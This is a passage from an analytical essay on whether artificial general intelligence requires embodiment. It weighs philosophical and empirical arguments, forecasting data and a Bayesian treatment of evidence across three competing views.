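# What would confirm or refute the claim that AGI requires embodiment

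## What the claim says and what a test of it must fix

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that could match people across all tasks that require intelligence. Existing systems match or beat people at some of these tasks and fail at others. The leading AI companies pursue AGI mainly with large neural networks that learn from text, images and computer code and have no body. Some researchers think this approach cannot succeed, however much data the systems learn from, because general intelligence grows out of having a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The strict form of this view is a *necessity claim* that no system can become an AGI without embodiment. If the claim is true, AGI will require capable robots, or at least good simulated bodies, and forecasts that extrapolate from chatbot progress may predict AGI too early.

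Two developments in 2026 show why the claim is hard to test. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

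In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what autonomous robots can do and put assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category, "early research stage". The closest demonstration they found was a robot in Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Robots did somewhat better at household chores. In September the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid had completed 56% of its attempts to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 homes that were new to it. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed.

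Whether this contrast counts against the necessity claim depends on what a person means by "embodiment", "AGI" and "requires". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the one on unit distances an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. An existence proof can refute a claim that something is impossible, but this one refutes only the narrow claim that no system without a body can do original mathematics of any importance. One theorem is far from demonstrating general ability.

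### Which bodies count

People who argue about embodiment have at least four things in mind: a robot body, a simulated body, sensory data such as video, and software tools. A body is a plausible ingredient of intelligence because it lets a system act, sense what changed, and learn from the difference. *Embodiment* here therefore means having a body, physical or simulated, whose actions change what the system senses next.

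A system that pushes a cup with a robot arm and sees it tip over through a camera counts as embodied. So does a network that controls a figure in a physics simulator and receives what the figure would see. Some defenders of the claim may object to including simulated bodies and require physical hardware and real friction. But robot makers already rely on simulation (Rivière and Denain mention SkildAI, which pretrains its systems in simulation across many shapes of robot), and anyone who excludes it needs to explain what a physical body adds that a good enough simulated one lacks.

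Learning from video does not qualify as embodiment, because a network can learn from recordings what a tipping cup looks like but cannot push the cup harder and see what happens. In practice, the difference can look small. Figure first trained its model on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, and that model completed 56% of the chores, while an otherwise comparable model that skipped this stage completed 9%. Human bodies made those recordings, but they also wrote every book. If data from embodied creatures were enough, every language model would already be embodied, and no result could count against the claim.

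Software tools are the hardest case because they do involve a loop, in which an agent's actions change its next input. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all open in August 2026. The AI agent works in a sealed environment with a command line, a text editor, algebra software and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When it submits a piece of a proof and Lean returns an error, the agent tries something else. But a body, in the sense that matters here, occupies a position in a physical or simulated space. The agent has no such position, so nothing it receives depends on where it is or how it moves.

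On this reading, Epoch's agent is a *disembodied system*, meaning one that its makers train and use without a physical or simulated body, though it may process images and use software tools. A broader definition could count a command line as a body, but then nearly every AI agent now in use would be embodied, and the necessity claim would rule out little more than chatbots without tools.

### Which AGI

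Liang's *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sees a debate beginning over the definition of AGI. For the claim that AGI requires embodiment, the most important distinction is between cognitive and full-task AGI. Here, a *cognitive AGI* is a system that matches people at intellectual tasks, such as proving theorems, planning a project or writing software. A *full-task AGI* also matches them at physical tasks, such as cooking, plumbing and assembling flat-pack furniture.

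The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two well-known questions that fall on roughly opposite sides of this line. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier one. Its four tests appear in an older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
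- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

None of this involves a robot. But the criteria for the harder question, about the "first general AI system", have included robotic ability, which the system must show by assembling a model car. That criterion was still in place on 15 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki stored a copy of the page.

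The forecasts differ accordingly. On 26 October 2026 the median for the weakly general system was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the first general AI system the median was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had forecast on one question and 1,900 on the other. (The early end of the first range lies a month before the forecast itself. Some of that may be forecasters who have not updated, but the older wording also dates the event to the day when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judging comes later.)

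The gap of a little over three years can't be attributed to the robot requirement alone, because the two questions differ in their other tests too. The gap has also shrunk quickly. On 30 October 2025 the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, more than five and a half years apart. Because there are two questions, two people can quote "the Metaculus date for AGI" and differ by years without disagreeing about embodiment.

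The Atari test complicates this further. The system has to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, so it learns by acting, and the character it steers has a position in a simulated space. Anyone who counts that as a simulated body can say that even the "weakly general" question requires embodiment, but only because its list of tests includes a video game. A fair test of the necessity claim for cognitive AGI would leave out such items or agree beforehand on how to treat them.

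### When the body is supposed to matter

"Requires" can mean three things here. A system might have to learn through a body during training but be able to work from a data centre afterwards. It might also need the body during use, and lose its general ability if the body were disconnected. Or the speaker may only mean that bodies are the practical route, and that a disembodied AGI is possible in principle but slower or more expensive to reach. The evidence that would refute the claim depends on both the reading and the kind of AGI, and for one of the six combinations no evidence would.

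| What "requires" means | What would refute it for cognitive AGI | What would refute it for full-task AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A body during training | A system that never had a body in training matches people at intellectual tasks | A system that never had a body in training, once connected to a robot, also matches people at physical tasks |
| A body during use | A system matches people at intellectual tasks with no body attached, whatever its training | Nothing, since physical tasks need a body by definition |
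| A body on the practical route | A disembodied system becomes a cognitive AGI before any embodied one does | A system with no bodily training becomes a full-task AGI before any other does |

The version of the claim in the cell marked "nothing" causes a lot of confusion. A system that cannot move anything cannot load a dishwasher, unless it is allowed to direct a person's hands through an earpiece, in which case it still relies on a body. This is true, but we learn nothing about intelligence from it. People who cite the towels and the IKEA shelf as proof that AGI needs a body are often defending this trivial version, while their listeners hear a much stronger one.

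The bold version concerns training and cognitive AGI. It is also the natural reading of the necessity claim, which is about what a system needs to *become* an AGI. One can describe a system that would refute this version, but checking such a system would require knowing how it learned as well as what it achieved. OpenAI's unit distance result, for example, came from an internal model, and people outside the company cannot inspect the model's training data to rule out robot recordings or time in simulated worlds.

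The training version is also substantive for full-task AGI, but clean test cases are rare. Many leading robot systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on robot data. If such a system one day did all the chores, a body would have been part of its training, so its success would not show whether training without one could have been enough.

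### What one success or many failures can show

A single AGI without a body would refute the claim that AGI requires embodiment, but neither success with a body nor failure without one would prove it. Mountaineers once made a similar claim, that climbing Everest required bottled oxygen. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit with oxygen in 1953, which left open whether they needed it. The failed attempts without oxygen were consistent with the claim, but also with the possibility that no climber who was good enough had yet had the right weather. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler refuted the claim in 1978 by reaching the summit without bottled oxygen. Using oxygen was still good practical advice, and most climbers still carry it.

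In the same way, one clear case of a disembodied AGI would refute the necessity claim, however many earlier attempts had failed. The case would be clear only if the system was an AGI in the agreed sense and had no body. No number of disembodied systems that fall short can prove the claim, since the next one may succeed. A robot that became an AGI would not prove it either, because it would show only that a body together with everything else in that robot was sufficient. Robots that fail at chores do not count against the claim, because someone can hold that AGI requires a body without holding that a body is enough.

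### How far an observation should move belief

Since nobody has produced a clear counterexample, the evidence so far can only make the claim more or less probable. The standard tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. It works on odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If prior odds are the odds before the observation and posterior odds the odds after it, then

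posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above one raises belief in the claim, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged. The asymmetry described in the last few paragraphs is a special case. A disembodied AGI is impossible if the claim is true, so observing one has a ratio of zero, which reduces any prior odds to zero. The failure of one more disembodied system is certain if the claim is true and still quite likely if it is false, because AGI is hard either way, so its ratio is only slightly above one.

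Even many of these weak pieces of evidence don't add up to near-certainty, because the failures mostly aren't independent. Ten language models of similar design, trained on similar data, tend to share weaknesses. After one fails a test, it isn't very surprising when the other nine fail too, whether or not AGI requires embodiment, so their failures add little evidence.

For the unit distance result, the ratio depends on the version of the claim. If the claim is that mathematical insight grows out of bodily experience, the result should have seemed very improbable, and the ratio is well below one. If the claim is that a body matters least in pure mathematics and that lacking one will matter more elsewhere, the result could have been expected, and the ratio is close to one. Both versions are coherent, but switching between them after the announcement isn't legitimate, so the two probabilities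 have to be on record before the result comes in.

The observation also needs to be stated carefully. For the 30 homes, it is that *a company reported* a 56% success rate for its own product. Companies have reason to publish good numbers whether or not robots in general are doing well, so this report is weaker evidence than an independent measurement of the same rate.

### From an observation to a date

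An observation can move the expected date of AGI by two routes. It can change how strongly one believes the necessity claim, and it can change how long one expects the embodied way of building AGI to take. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *E* the expected wait for AGI if builders have to go through bodies, and *M* the expected wait for whichever approach gets there first, embodied or disembodied. Treating *E* and *M* as independent of the claim for simplicity,

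expected wait = *p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *M*.

*M* can never be longer than *E*, so stronger belief in the claim either makes the forecast date later or leaves it unchanged. The size of the delay depends on the difference between *E* and *M*. A person who expects capable robots almost as soon as capable disembodied systems can completely change their mind about embodiment while barely changing their forecast.

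Progress in robotics affects the forecast mainly through *E*. If next year's robots could do the chores in unfamiliar homes nine times out of ten, that would do little to show that bodies are necessary, but it would shorten the embodied route and so bring the expected date closer. The date would move most for someone who accepts the claim, because with *p* at one the forecast depends entirely on *E*. Someone who rejects the claim and expects a disembodied system to arrive first would barely change their forecast.

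Forecasters already treat robot news this way. In June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030, though only 19 people had forecast. New robot models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind were listed among the factors hastening the date, and the need to handle several components at once with millimetre precision was listed among those delaying it. In February, Rivière and Denain found that no robot had yet attempted to assemble a complete PC.

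The two routes can also have opposite effects on the date. If disembodied systems stalled while robots advanced quickly, belief in the claim might rise, which would make the date later, while *E* fell, which would make it earlier. Progress in disembodied systems can also shorten the embodied route. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* asked whether humanoid robots are not very useful today because of bad bodies or bad brains. To the extent that the brains are the problem, better vision and language models should help, since many robot makers build on them.

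All of this concerns the date of the first AGI, which a single prototype would settle. Widespread use of robots is a separate, later matter. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that even if robot capabilities jumped overnight, factories would need time to catch up. Another speaker in the Asterisk conversation estimated that going from a working humanlike prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Those years belong in a forecast of how AGI changes physical work, and adding them to *E* would overstate how much the necessity claim delays AGI.

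## Three views and what each predicts

A likelihood ratio is only useful if people on each side say in advance what they expect to see. In the debate about embodiment, most authors instead argue about what intelligence is and leave readers to work out which observations would fit their view.

Some researchers hold that AGI requires a body. Others think it requires *grounding* or a *world model*, but that a system could acquire these without a robot body. Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for that does not depend only on other symbols. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. A third group holds that text, images and digital interaction can be enough.

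### View 1: a body is necessary

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on how people learn skills. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, uses driving as an example. A novice follows a rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice the driver starts to go by the sound of the engine, and an expert changes gear without consulting any rule. Dreyfus concluded that experts are not simply following rules quickly and unconsciously. He argued that giving a machine more rules would not help, because it would need further rules to decide which of them mattered in a given situation. People avoid this regress, he thought, because their bodies and needs make some things stand out, so that a chair, for example, looks like something to sit on to a creature that has knees and gets tired.

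Dreyfus mainly criticised symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a program to apply, and his criticism was largely right. But neural networks also acquire skills without explicit rules, so showing that skill is not rule-following no longer shows that it requires a body. Dreyfus replied in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models are some evidence against this, since they usually interpret an instruction the way the person meant it, although some of their mistakes look unlike human ones.

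Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common-sense facts, cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample to Dreyfus's view. She was blind and had never used her hands, yet she had learned a great deal from books read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body that other people could move around in the world. That is true, but such a body does much less than the body of a driver changing gear.

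Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to embodiment from engineering. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he rejected the usual design, in which a robot builds an internal model of the room, uses it to plan and then moves. His robots had layers that each linked sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. No layer held a model of the whole room, because the robot could sense the room directly. One robot, Herbert, wandered around MIT offices collecting drink cans.

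Brooks supported this approach with a timeline. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. Moving and sensing therefore took most of that time to evolve, and he inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once those are in place.

AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Last May a language model disproved a conjecture of Erdős, while robots still could not assemble a shelf. Strictly, this does not contradict Brooks, who said what would be easy once robots could act well. But it suggests that reasoning can come first, at least for systems that learn from what people have written.

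#### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the *symbol grounding problem* and illustrated it with a dictionary.

Imagine someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up the character for "horse" and finds characters that mean "a large animal that people ride", but to her they are only shapes. She looks up the one for "large" and finds more shapes, including the character for "small", whose entry leads back to "large". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains that anyone who continues this way eventually comes full circle without learning a single meaning. She may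 notice that the character for "horse" often appears near the one for "ride", and with enough patience she might even pass a written test, but she still would not know that any of it was about horses.

An English speaker could do better with the same dictionary because, like a codebreaker, she could match its patterns to a language and a world she already knows. Only some words have to get their meaning from outside the dictionary, and definitions can supply the rest. In Harnad's example, a person who has learned by sight what horses and stripes are can recognise her first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

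If the argument works, it shows that some symbols need a link to something other than symbols, but not that this link must depend on the system's own movements. A camera might be enough, in which case the argument would support View 2 better than View 1. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), also point out that Harnad aimed the argument only at symbolic AI and thought the problem could be solved by combining symbols with neural networks.

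Harnad later discussed language models in *Language Writ Large* (2024). According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argues that training on pictures as well as text merely replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, since the pictures also reach the network as statistics. But the pictures from a robot's camera also reach its network as numbers, so if the robot has an advantage, it must come from being able to act.

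#### Why acting might matter

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl argue in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (2024) that a language model cannot properly care whether what it says is true. It learns from a largely fixed data set assembled by engineers and does not look for information it lacks. An agent that had to keep itself going in the world would have a reason to care, because false beliefs would get it into trouble. The three also expect such an agent to learn causes as well as correlations, since it could change something and see what followed.

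Their main experimental evidence is a study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein, published in 1963. One kitten turned a carousel by walking, while another rode on it and received the same visual input without controlling its movement. The walking kitten developed normal vision and the passenger did not. This is good evidence that acting matters for learning to use one's eyes. But Held and Hein tested abilities such as stretching out a paw before landing on a surface, and the passengers caught up after about two days of free movement. The study gives little support to the claim that mathematics or planning needs a body.

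Paolo and colleagues also define embodiment unusually broadly. They count a router that senses network traffic and adapts to it as embodied, and say future personal assistants built on language models could be embodied agents in a "symbolic realm". Neither has a position in physical or simulated space, so neither has a body in the sense used here. If such an assistant became an AGI, it would refute the necessity claim, but Paolo and colleagues could reasonably call it a success for their programme.

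#### What text leaves out

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a sentence is one interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. For example, whether someone can eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether the person is allergic, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Even if ripeness is the only issue, the explanation ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without coming to harm. They also argue that a system can't plan a feasible route without knowing how much headroom its body needs and how much weight the floor will bear, so high-level reasoning can't be cleanly separated from the body that carries out the plan.

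Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) compares the physical world with the board game Othello. A list of moves determines the whole position on an Othello board, and researchers have read the position from the internal state of a network trained only on such lists. This doesn't imply that text determines the state of the physical world. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. Even in Othello, the network partly learned shortcuts that fail in some legal games.

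Spiegel suspects that language models depend on a vast number of such shortcuts. A model could learn to accept "the apple is in the fridge" and reject "the fridge is in the apple" through something like a grammar rule for each pair of nouns, without any notion of size. He also rejects the popular remedy of joining separately trained components for language, vision and action, which he calls "sure to fail in the near term". He argues that the components connect ideas too loosely and that the resulting system copies concepts people have formed instead of learning to form its own.

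Spiegel defines a true AGI as one that can, among other things, repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. This is full-task AGI, and the definition automatically excludes any system with no way to act. His substantive claim is that AGI needs a physical understanding of the world and that today's training methods will not produce it.

#### The known examples

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It counts simulated bodies as embodiment. Its reasoning is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that evolution connects the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees with that of humans.

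Those examples all have cells and a metabolism too, but few people think AGI needs either. Bakshi, who defends embodiment as one of 23 constraints on general intelligence, acknowledges that researchers have only the human case to study and that the argument for necessity is weaker for embodiment than for symbol grounding.

#### What would change their minds

Neither Tan and Jaiswal nor Spiegel name a result that would refute their claim. Paolo and colleagues and Fellous and colleagues give reasons for it but don't say what would refute it either. Brooks ended *Intelligence without Representation* by leaving the matter to experiments with real robots in real surroundings. Those experiments could show whether his approach works, but not whether every approach without a body must fail.

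Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning AI researchers will not be fully convinced that a system is an AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. This prediction could turn out to be false, but it is about what persuades researchers, and someone could reject the claim that AGI requires embodiment and still want to see the robot demonstration. The word "discerning" also makes the prediction harder to refute, since a defender could say that anyone who was convinced earlier lacked discernment.

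Bakshi gives the most explicit condition for refuting his view. He predicts that, within one generation of models, no single advance will produce proportional gains on tests that need a body and tests that don't. One model release would prove him wrong if its gains on the two kinds of test were within a factor of two of each other, using the same weights and no task-specific training. He suggests robot simulators for the first kind and mathematics and logic tests for the second. But this condition tests whether progress in one area carries over to the other. A model that had spent years in a robot could meet it, which would refute Bakshi's prediction but not the claim that AGI requires embodiment.

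Two other predictions are bolder. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that embodiment is essential for humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. A disembodied system that produced a major new theory would count heavily against their view. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to the *NeuroAI* report, expects systems based on language models to know far more than any person but only to mix old ideas in new ways. He thinks humanlike AI needs some form of embodiment and predicts that the first genuine examples will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models. The date makes his prediction easier to check than most claims in the debate, but the limit he expects on language models is harder to test, because much good mathematics could also be described as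 mixing old ideas in new ways.

The arguments for View 1 also imply a prediction that its defenders seldom state. If general intelligence grows out of bodily experience, training a system through a body should improve its intellectual work too. A robot that learned to cook and became better only at cooking would be weak evidence for View 1. The evidence would be much stronger if the robot also became better at planning experiments than an otherwise similar system without a body.

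### View 2: grounding or a world model is necessary, but a robot body is not

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text carries too little information. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and a person reading for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun put the flow of data along the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second, so the child has received

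16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or more than 50 times as much as the language model.

That ratio depends heavily on the assumed data rate. In later talks LeCun assumed about 2 megabytes per second, which lowers the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. With this lower total and the larger training sets of newer models, the two amounts are about equal. His argument still holds without the larger ratio, because it requires only that a small child takes in a comparable amount of data in four years, almost none of it text.

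A more serious objection is that bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before, whereas a sentence such as "glass breaks when it hits concrete" summarizes many observations. LeCun replies that the repetition is useful, because a network learns by predicting one part of its input from another and could learn nothing from data without regularities. That explains why video is good training material, but not how many bytes of video are worth one byte of text.

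Children born blind become generally intelligent without any of the data LeCun counts. They have other senses, but touch depends a good deal on moving one's own hands, so defending the argument by appealing to touch brings it closer to View 1. LeCun's calculation also leaves out action. A child carried everywhere would receive as many bytes per second as one who walked, and the passenger kitten saw what the walking kitten saw. The calculation is therefore an argument for training on video, but it leaves open whether the learner has to control what it sees.

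LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system built around a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can choose among them before it moves. Tan and Jaiswal, who defend View 1, complain that LeCun's work on world models barely mentions embodiment. But LeCun has made a falsifiable prediction about whether a model trained on text can learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table.

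#### An argument from four properties

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, base their argument for View 2 on a definition of intelligence. They take five established definitions and extract four properties that they think together satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They then ask what each property requires.

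- Motivation requires some way to rank states as better or worse. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so the values must come from something outside them.
- Prediction does not even need grounding. Language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- Understanding causality requires interaction, because an agent has to see which of its actions change what. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
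- Learning from experience requires a ranking of states and a way to reach better ones. Programs that learned chess and Go by trial and error had both.

They conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment, because none of the four explicitly requires a body and three require grounding. To illustrate, they imagine a language model that runs on a server and has to earn a certain amount of money. It can read and write files, run code, make its own tools and use the internet. A human transfers money and completes identity checks for it, but only on its instructions. The agent sells software and data processing, tracks what earns most and does more of it.

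The conclusion depends on the definition. A chess program that learned from its own games has a goal, predicts its opponent's replies, finds out which moves lead where and improves with experience. On a generous reading it has all four properties, but it can only play chess. The four properties may describe some degree of intelligence, but they do not guarantee *general* intelligence. Defenders of View 1 can accept all four steps and still say that going from chess to everything else requires a body.

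The second dependence concerns the physical world. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as mastery of an agent's environment and conclude that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. But one of their five source definitions, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". If that range includes kitchens and building sites, the agent does need physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions, but they don't name any observation that would change their minds.

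They restrict *embodiment* to presence in the physical world, so a figure walking around a simulated house has no body in their sense, though it does under the broader definition used here. Their internet agent is the better example because it is disembodied under both definitions, but it is hypothetical.

Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because building a rich and consistent digital environment is hard, and they allow that a body may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition. They therefore side with View 1 if "requires" refers to the practical route to AGI. They also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. If it can, a text-only system could already have the grounding they require, and View 2 and View 3 would differ only on interaction.

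### View 3: text, images and digital interaction can suffice

Functionalists hold that intelligence is a kind of information processing and does not depend on the material that carries it out. Ma and Narayanan trace this position in AI to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised system of physical symbols could produce general intelligent action. On this view, a hand contributes to thought only by delivering information and responding to commands. If another source delivered equivalent information, the processing and the intelligence could be the same.

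Functionalism implies that a perfect simulation of a body would do as well as a body, which most defenders of View 1 already accept. It doesn't imply that a library contains equivalent information. A functionalist can still believe that the processing has to include a loop of moving and sensing, so functionalism allows for View 3 but doesn't make it likely.

#### Chalmers on thinking without senses

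*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) considers the stronger claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the sense-thought thesis. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense and says his arguments apply equally if the thesis is about sensing and moving together. To refute the thesis, he needs only to show that a *pure thinker* is possible, meaning a being that thinks but has never been able to sense.

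Chalmers begins with an eleventh-century thought experiment by Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers notes that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has unused senses. His own example is an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of such a system without contradiction, and Chalmers holds that anything we can conceive in this way is possible unless there is a reason to reject the inference.

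He then considers objections that could defeat his argument, such as that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, or that all thinking involves the body or motor action. In each case he separates a strong thesis about *all* thought from a weak thesis about *some* thought, and argues that the evidence favours the weak one. The concept of red may well depend on vision, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two depends on any sense. Even if every human concept had a sensory basis, that would do little to rule out a machine whose concepts did not.

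Unlike most authors in this debate, Chalmers names a discovery that would count against his view, namely that all genuine thinking involves some hidden state that requires sensing. A machine without that state would not be thinking but doing something similar, which he calls "schminking". He sees no convincing candidate for such a state, and adds that AI systems that schmink would be on a par with humans who think. For AGI, that parity matters more than whether the system counts as thinking, because a system that performed every intellectual task by schminking would still match people at those tasks.

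Philosophers dispute whether everything conceivable is possible, and a being that can think about arithmetic is a long way from AGI. Chalmers accepts that thought without senses has significant limits, and he thinks a human born with no functioning senses would very likely never learn to think. He says he aims only to rebut one argument that language models cannot think. If he is right, the claim that AGI requires embodiment has to rest on something about *general* intelligence, or about how a system could acquire it, rather than on the nature of thought itself.

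#### Text as a record of other people's experience

The other main argument for View 3 is that language models can learn from text what people learned through their bodies. People drop cups, burn their hands and get lost, and then write about it. Because the world caused those events, patterns in the text partly reflect patterns in the world. In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary, but they also observe that language models trained only on text seem to have an internal model of the world, while noting that not everyone agrees.

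Tan and Jaiswal are right that people know which bananas are safe because somebody ate them, but the person answering the question need not have eaten one. Most people know that certain mushrooms are deadly without having tried one. Acquiring this knowledge first required bodies, but others then learned it through words. The necessity claim, however, is that the system itself needs a body.

Inherited experience has two plausible limits. The first is that people can't put everything they know into words. A cyclist who balances perfectly, for example, may be unable to say how. This matters a lot for full-task AGI and perhaps not much for cognitive AGI. The second limit, raised by Spiegel, is that a model trained on finished concepts may never learn how people arrived at them. If so, disembodied systems should do well on familiar material and fail on problems that require a new idea. Original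 research is the obvious place to test this.

Proponents of View 3 seldom say what would change their minds. If a system performs badly, they can always say that it needs more data or a larger network. Their view would be easier to refute if they named an ability and a level of training effort, and agreed that a system's failure to show the ability at that level would count against the view.

### Where the predictions differ

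The table summarises what each view predicts about four kinds of evidence. Few of these authors made explicit forecasts, so most entries are inferences from their arguments. *Unseen homes* are homes that a robot's makers did not collect training data from or adjust the robot for. A *plateau* is a lasting halt or marked slowing in the improvement of measured ability while training effort keeps growing. A *text-only system* is a disembodied system trained only on text.

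Original science distinguishes View 1 from View 3 most clearly, provided that View 1's defenders say beforehand which kinds of science they expect to be out of reach. It distinguishes View 2 from View 3 less clearly, because an agent that works with a proof checker gets the kind of consistent feedback that Ma and Narayanan ask for. A plateau in text-only systems would fit View 1 and View 2 equally well, and the two views would differ only on whether video and digital interaction were enough to end it.

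Robots are the hardest evidence to interpret because good robots are compatible with all three views. The views differ on where the improvement comes from. Many vision-language-action models extend the kind of multimodal training that Spiegel expects to fail. If these models became reliable in homes they weren't trained in, their success would count against Spiegel's forecast, even though they all have bodies.

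| View | Novel science by disembodied systems | Physical knowledge without action | Robots in unseen homes | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. A body is necessary** | Isolated results, mainly in formal fields such as mathematics; no broad ability to form new theories | Remains patchy and breaks down in unfamiliar situations | Reliability comes mainly from robots' own experience, which also improves their intellectual work | Disembodied systems level off even with video and software tools; training through a body restarts progress |
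| **2. Grounding or a world model is necessary** | Possible where the system gets dependable feedback, for example from a proof checker; much harder from text alone | Video or interaction can teach much of it; text alone cannot | Systems that first learn to predict from video need relatively little robot data | Text-only systems level off; video or digital interaction restarts progress without a body |
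| **3. Text, images and digital interaction can suffice** | Becomes more frequent and spreads from mathematics to other fields | Keeps improving with more data and better training | Better pretrained models make robots better; slow progress in robotics does not hold up cognitive AGI | Plateaus are temporary and end without a body, through more data, computing power or better methods |

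## New science, mathematics and planning by systems without bodies

Most arguments for View 1 imply that a system without a body will at best get isolated results in formal fields. By December 2026 such systems had produced hundreds of pieces of new mathematics, many of which have not yet been checked, and one disputed finding in biology. They had learned to play unfamiliar games and could sometimes finish software tasks that would take a skilled person two working days.

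These systems come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic. They learned from images as well as text, and much of their later training was trial and error in software. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever worked. Their successes therefore help show whether a system needs a body, but they don't show whether text alone would have been enough. Since outsiders can't inspect the training data, this section assumes that robots and simulated bodies played no important part in it.

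### Mathematics

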